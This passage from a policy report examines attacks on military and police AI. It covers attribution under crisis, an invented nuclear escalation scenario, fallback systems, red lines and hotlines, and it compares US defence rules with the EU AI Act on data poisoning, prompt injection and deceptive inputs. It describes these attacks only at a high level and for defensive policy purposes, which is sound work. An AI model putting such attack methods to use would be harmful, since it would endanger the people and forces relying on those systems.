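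A crisis can cause more faults in military AI as well as more attacks on it, because it brings conditions unlike the training data, such as unusual troop movements and new jamming. A government that raises only its estimate of attacks will blame the enemy too often.

Investigators can look for further evidence, but how strongly it points to an attack also depends on whether there is a crisis. Suppose they find a trace of an intruder after 80 per cent of attacks and after 10 per cent of faults, because networks always contain some suspicious activity. Finding a trace raises the chance that the failure was an attack from 5 to about 30 per cent on a calm day, and from 50 to about 89 per cent in a crisis.

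During a crisis, nobody can measure how likely it is that an attack caused a failure, so officials have to estimate this from what they believe about the enemy. If they mistake a malfunction for an attack, they may think the enemy more aggressive and be quicker to blame it for the next failure. They can also mistake an attack for a malfunction, and an attacker can exploit this by striking on a calm day, when a failure looks routine.

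### Who did it

Even if officials are sure of an attack, they may not know who carried it out. RAND found that the spread of the technology gives non-state groups the means to attack AI and makes attribution harder. Suppose officials in the crisis example are 89 per cent sure of an attack and think any attack had a 70 per cent chance of coming from the rival state. They can be only about 62 per cent sure that the rival attacked them. A third party that wants the two states to fight would have good reason to attack during such a crisis.

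Commercial networks also make it harder to tell an attack from a malfunction. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* notes that armed forces now rely on cloud services, satellites and undersea cables that they do not control. A cable's owner may learn of damage first and have commercial reasons to say little about it.

Exercises provide some evidence that officials would struggle with such a case. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American unrest over AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. The games involved propaganda and protests as well as sabotage, so a single failed military system might be easier to explain. Players also had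 far less time than a real investigation would allow, though perhaps more than a missile warning would.

### Two false alarms

In September 1983, Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and refused to report a confirmed attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

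Four years earlier, the headquarters of the North American air defence command had mistakenly sent out a recorded exercise as if it were a real missile attack. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that American air-defence aircraft took off, but built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. No strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

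Neither case involved a learned model. Both were false alarms, so officers had a warning to examine. Petrov could ask whether an attack with only five missiles made sense. An officer whose screen goes blank has no warning to assess and has to look for the explanation in other systems, which an attacker may also have disabled.

### How a limited attack can become a nuclear danger

RAND's final finding concerns the entanglement of conventional and nuclear command systems, where both kinds of force depend on the same equipment. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, explains the danger in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

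SIPRI gives the example of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The victim might respond as if someone had attacked its nuclear forces. With invented details, such a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, A and B, could develop like this:

| Minutes after the failure | Event | What A's officials can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software that finds missile launches in satellite data stops reporting | Something is wrong with the warning system |
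| 5 | Technicians restart it and it fails again | A lasting fault and an attack are both possible |
| 10 | Missile-defence and nuclear commanders both report a loss of warning | The failure affects both, but its purpose is unclear |
| 20 | Intelligence officers see B's aircraft preparing to take off | An attack has become more likely |
| 30 | Military chiefs ask A's leader to move the mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases | Waiting could leave the missiles exposed |

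In this example, B disabled the software to blind A's missile defences before a conventional strike on one airfield. B has no plans to attack A's nuclear forces, but A's leader cannot know that. Moving the nuclear missiles protects them and lets A wait. But B sees them leaving their bases and may think A is about to fire.

SIPRI calls escalation inadvertent if a state did not expect its action to cross the other side's threshold, which describes B's mistake. If the software had failed on its own and A had responded to an imagined attack, the escalation would have been accidental. The events in the table would look the same to A in either case until minute 20, and perhaps afterwards, because B's aircraft could be preparing for an exercise.

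The time available depends on a state's nuclear posture. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a policy of launching on warning can leave a leader only minutes, while other situations may allow days or weeks. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to act on a mistaken warning.

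Entanglement does not make nuclear use automatic. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia has widened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons to include drone attacks, but it has not responded to these strikes with a nuclear weapon. However, Russia knew who had carried out the strikes and could see the damage. When a warning system fails for no visible reason, a state has to guess whether it was attacked and by whom.

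Homeland Security Newswire warns that poisoned data can spread beyond its target system and may lead to escalation the attacker did not intend.

### Escalation through working AI

According to SIPRI, AI outside the nuclear forces can raise the danger even when it works, because decision-support systems may push leaders towards action and leave them less time to think. False output can have the same effect, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship showed.

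SIPRI also worries about AI that makes it easier to find mobile launchers and submarines. A state can retaliate after a first strike only if some of these weapons survive. If it fears losing them, it may fire early. SIPRI expects larger and more varied arsenals to remain fairly safe in the near term, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

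The effect of disabling a military AI depends on its job. Losing a system that warns of incoming missiles puts pressure on its owner to act, while losing one that hunts for the other side's missiles could make the other side feel safer. The same satellites and software can serve both purposes, so an attacker may think he is stopping the search for his missiles while his victim experiences a loss of missile warning.

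### Whether AI adds anything new

Kunertova (2026) is less alarmed in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Kunertova argues that military AI has no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change because commanders come to depend on AI to see, decide and act. In the future that Kunertova considers most plausible, NATO can manage the dangers with disciplined cyber security and reliable power supplies.

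Kunertova's evidence comes from documents, interviews and a closed workshop of experts in Washington. The participants ranked possible responses to an imaginary mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics unacceptable over NATO territory. They thought that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties drive escalation, and that whether the attacker used AI matters little.

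This is only weak evidence against RAND's concerns, because RAND studied attacks on AI, while the workshop's drones were a visible attack made with AI, which officials would not mistake for a software crash. The two reports largely agree about attacks on AI. Kunertova also expects interference to be hard to distinguish from system failure, and thinks an attack on AI that is essential to a military unit may justify a stronger response than the usual exchange of cyberattacks.

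They differ more in how they classify the problem. RAND wants governments to treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability, not just a technical cyber security problem. Kunertova could be right that the vulnerabilities are not new in kind without refuting RAND's findings. Saltini contradicts her more directly, arguing that AI is open to attack in ways that older military platforms are not. The tyres on Russia's bombers suggest that Saltini is partly right, because a disguise that fools only the model gets past even good cyber security.

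### Fallback systems and shared records

A fallback system reduces the need to find out quickly what went wrong. If A can still watch for missiles with radar, its leader has time to wait for the technicians. RAND, Kunertova and Saltini all recommend some form of backup, and SIPRI says operators should check information against several sources.

A backup can also help to identify an attack. Suppose the main system and the backup each have an ordinary fault on 2 per cent of days, independently of each other. Both will then fail by accident on 0.04 per cent of days. If an enemy disables both on 0.5 per cent of days during a crisis, about 93 per cent of double failures will be attacks. But if both systems run on a cloud service that breaks down on 1 per cent of days, they will fail together by accident more often, and the share that are attacks falls to about 32 per cent.

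Staff have to practise with the backup, or they will lose the skills it requires. The backup may also be too slow to replace the AI completely. A headquarters that has cut its staff because of the AI cannot bring them back quickly, so it needs to decide in advance which tasks to drop if the AI fails.

RAND also recommends that allies share information about incidents and review serious ones. This would improve the estimate of f, the rate of ordinary faults. At 2 per cent, one country sees about 7 faults a year, while ten allies with the same system would see about 73 and could learn much more about what a normal fault looks like. But an enemy who stole the shared record would learn the system's weaknesses and could make his attack resemble a common fault.

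### Clear or ambiguous red lines

RAND and Kunertova disagree most sharply about what to tell an adversary. RAND recommends clear red lines, so that adversaries do not cross one by mistake. Kunertova recommends warning that interference could have serious consequences, but keeping the exact thresholds and responses secret. NATO would also hide the inner workings of its most sensitive AI, so that an enemy could not judge what an attack would achieve.

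A clear line would have helped in the example of A and B, since B did not realise that it was touching A's nuclear warning system. But an adversary who knows the exact line can operate just below it, and can use a list of protected systems to find the important ones. Secrecy avoids this but makes honest mistakes more likely. It may also worry allies, who cannot easily judge the reliability of a system that nobody will describe to them.

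A government could state publicly that nuclear warning systems are off limits and stay vague about the rest. But any red line is hard to enforce if the government cannot tell an attack from a fault. If it is only 50 per cent sure it was attacked, it must either let a possible attack go unpunished or risk punishing someone innocent.

Kunertova also wants NATO's members to agree privately on thresholds and to give commanders authority in advance for cases where time is short. Advance authority is sensible for protective steps, such as switching to a backup, but it would be dangerous for retaliation, because commanders would be acting in the minutes when the cause of a failure is least certain.

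### What a hotline can settle

RAND recommends communication channels with adversaries, and SIPRI suggests military hotlines and rules for notifying other states. Using a hotline to ask the other side whether it attacked provides little evidence. If an innocent state always denies an attack and a guilty one denies it 95 per cent of the time, a denial lowers a 50 per cent chance of guilt to only about 49 per cent.

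A hotline is more useful if the other side can offer something that a guilty state would be reluctant to give. B could ground its aircraft for an hour while A repairs its software, which B would be unlikely to agree to if it needed that hour to attack. A could also use the line to tell B that it is moving its missiles as a precaution. A would have to decide whether to admit that its warning system is down, since that would help an enemy who is about to attack.

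States can settle some of this before a crisis, for instance by announcing large exercises in advance so that aircraft preparing for take-off are less likely to look like the start of a war. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes a modest foundation for wider talks in a November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement does not ensure that the person deciding has a working warning system, or knows why it has stopped working.

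## What the law demands: the US weapons directive and the EU AI Act

Two of the few legal texts that deal directly with attacks on AI systems are an American order on weapons and a European regulation on civilian AI. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets conditions for weapons that can find or attack targets by themselves. It is an internal order of the Department of Defense, so it binds only the department, which can change it without a vote in Congress. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that sell AI in the EU and to organisations that use it there. A company that neglects its security duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

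### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that picks its own target from what its camera sees is autonomous in this sense. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a drone that steers itself towards a tank its operator has marked, although its software may find, track and rank possible targets. The directive covers both, but not cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

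Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are some supervised defences, such as a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a base. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed substantially. An unmodified weapon keeps its approval even if the enemy invents a new disguise, but the service that owns the weapon must monitor whether such changes call for more tests.

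Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the review under the original 2012 directive. A defence official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons.

### Tests, tampering and loss of control

The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A fixed set of test pictures would not be enough, because an adaptive adversary switches methods when the old one stops working, as KataGo's attackers did. Testers can ignore attacks that work only in a laboratory, because the countermeasures must be "practicable", so the range of attacks they test depends largely on who decides what an enemy could do in the field.

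The US weapons directive's definition of failure covers failures caused by decoys, jamming, cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain, as well as by software errors. An army therefore cannot excuse a system that misses two Marines under a cardboard box by arguing that the software worked and the enemy deceived it.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI on new data. This clause addresses slow repair, which worried Schuyler Moore at Central Command, but it sets no time limit.

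Protection against tampering and break-ins must match the harm that an intruder could cause. To prevent loss of control, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get instructions from an operator. If an enemy has jammed its radio link, it cannot get instructions and must stop. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off.

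In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review at the request of any of four senior officials. The duty to test remains, but senior officials no longer verify at that review that the tests were realistic, so a rushed test is more likely to go unnoticed.

### Whether a chatbot that recommends targets is covered

A chatbot that recommends targets probably falls outside the directive if it is separate from any weapon. It cannot attack anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The argument for including it is that it can identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank them, and the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons covers weapon systems whose software does any of these things.

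The answer therefore depends on whether the chatbot is part of a weapon system. The department's dictionary defines that term as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. A chatbot built into a missile launcher's control station would probably qualify, but the Maven Smart System probably would not, because it supports planning for many units and weapons. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo is even less likely to qualify, because it produced an intelligence report.

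CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which it acknowledges would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the current definitions.

Even if the directive covered the chatbot, it would require tests but no senior review as long as an operator chose each target. If software passed the chatbot's choice straight to a weapon that then fired, the combined system would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon.

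### The revision ordered in 2026

No change to the directive in 2025 is publicly known. On 5 June 2026, according to CSIS, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Later in September, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, drawing on a Washington Post report, said that the new version was still not public (*미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*). The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

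According to the Post's anonymous sources, American and Russian diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons removed a requirement from a draft text that humans review AI-selected targets before an attack. The draft was not legally binding, but it could have become the basis for a treaty.

### What Congress added

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy for the armed forces. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and covers AI that the directive leaves out, including chatbots and unarmed drones.

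Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with or copying models, and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring.

Section 1513 concerns the companies that supply the AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and theft, and then change its purchasing rules to make contractors follow it. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems. Congress set a deadline for a progress report but none for the framework. Contractors have no new duties under this section until the department changes its rules.

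A third provision, Section 1533, requires by June 2027 a framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025)). According to Lawfare, the department is unlikely to apply it with as much attention to safety as the text suggests, but Congress and the Pentagon agree more on cyber security.

New rules may soon replace these provisions. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft for 2027 and a House draft that leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

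### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security, and to maintain it throughout their working life. They must withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against:

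- poisoned training data
- poisoned components that someone else has trained
- inputs designed to cause a mistake
- attacks on confidential information
- flaws in the model

The duty on pre-trained components means that a company building police software on another firm's model cannot limit its checks to its own data. But Article 15 does not set a maximum error rate or specify how hard a system must be to attack successfully. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details.

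On several points the two texts take different approaches:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Measures against them, where appropriate |
| Poisoned data | Not named, but supply-chain infiltration counts as a cause of failure | Named explicitly |
| Loss of control | The weapon stops or asks an operator | People must be able to override or stop the system |
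| Check before use | Three senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | The developer or an outside body |
| Emergencies | The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review | Police may start using a system before an authority approves it, but must stop if it refuses |

The directive is more specific than the AI Act about the opponent, but less specific about the methods of attack. A developer could comply with either and still sell a system that a determined attacker can fool.

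### Which police uses are high-risk, and from when

An annex to the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, which for the police include identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, recognising emotions, judging the reliability of evidence, profiling suspects and estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. A number-plate reader identifies a car, so it is not on the list unless the police also use it for something like profiling. Software that only drafts an officer's report probably isn't on the list either, although false statements in a report can affect a case as much as a wrong match.

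The Act goes further for face recognition. It bans the police from using it live in public places to identify people, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt its police by law if it considers this requirement disproportionate.

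High-risk duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to the listed police uses, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Under the 2024 text, public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so a police force that buys face recognition shortly before the duties begin may use it for years without these protections.

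The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies it. If the police start to use a military system, the Act applies to that use.

### Three systems under both laws

| System | Directive 3000.09 | 2026 defence act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Does not apply | Does not apply | High-risk |
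| Recognition model in a US military drone | Applies if the drone is armed | Applies | Does not apply |
| Weapon detector in a school | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably not high-risk |

A developer that supplies face recognition to a European police force will have to protect it against poisoned data and disguises such as patterned glasses. The developer has no such duty when it sells the same service to an American force. If it sells one version everywhere, Americans may also benefit from the European law.

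The US directive requires the department to test an armed drone that carries a recognition model against an enemy who uses decoys and disguises. The directive does not apply to an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even if it carries the same model and sends its results to a crew that fires a missile. The 2026 defence act partly fills this gap by covering the model wherever the department uses it. Neither these US rules nor the EU AI Act covers a European army's drone, though national rules may.

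**A weapon detector in a school.** The AI Act's education category covers software that watches for cheating in exams, but not software that looks for guns. A weapon detector doesn't identify people either, so it is probably not high-risk even in Europe. Adding face recognition to identify intruders would make it high-risk. The system that missed the gun in Nashville and mistook a crisp packet for one in Baltimore County is outside all three laws. An American school has to rely on its contract, consumer protection law and the courts, which mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Schools run by the Department of Defense are an exception, because the defence act covers AI the department buys.

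### Whether security tests should be compulsory

A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. Afterwards, the vendor has its money, and staff may have built their work around the product, as Maven's users had with Claude. The IAPS memo's purchasing standards reflect this reasoning. It applies even more strongly to police forces and schools, which have little bargaining power and cannot afford to hire skilled attackers to test a product. One compulsory test before sale would serve every customer that buys the same product.

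Senator Ruben Gallego makes a related argument about weapons. He warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June that a hasty revision of the directive could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risk if it compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). A summary on the U.S. Senate website also includes a question about adversaries who deliberately cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons. If such an accident killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which could help an enemy more than disabling the weapon would. Gallego's letter concerns testing before weapons are fielded, not a general duty to test before purchase.

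The opposing argument is that an army also takes a risk when it waits. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes revised US targeting doctrine, under which the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Similar reasoning applies to defences against drones, because a base without them is exposed during testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth wrote in a memo of 28 September that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

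Suppose a test takes T months, each month of delay costs D, and the test has a probability q of finding and fixing an exploit that would otherwise cause harm H. The test is worthwhile if

qH > TD

With T = 3, D = 10 and H = 200, q must exceed 15 per cent. If the test takes one month, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Hegseth's memo requires each service to accept results that another has already obtained, which reduces T without dropping the test. It also allows temporary approval where tests indicate a low or manageable risk. But it bars services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If officials count only changes to the equipment as material, they may overlook a new enemy trick.

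Nobody has published good figures for q, which depends heavily on who does the testing. A vendor that checks its product against last year's attacks may find almost nothing, while a skilled team with realistic access may find what an enemy would. So a law that requires a test without specifying who runs it could cause the full delay and provide little protection.

Congress left the dispute to the Department of Defense, which wants AI systems quickly. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing down AI. Military competition does not justify a school skipping the tests on an AI weapons detector. Pupils would go without the detector for a few more months, but the school could use metal detectors or guards in the meantime.
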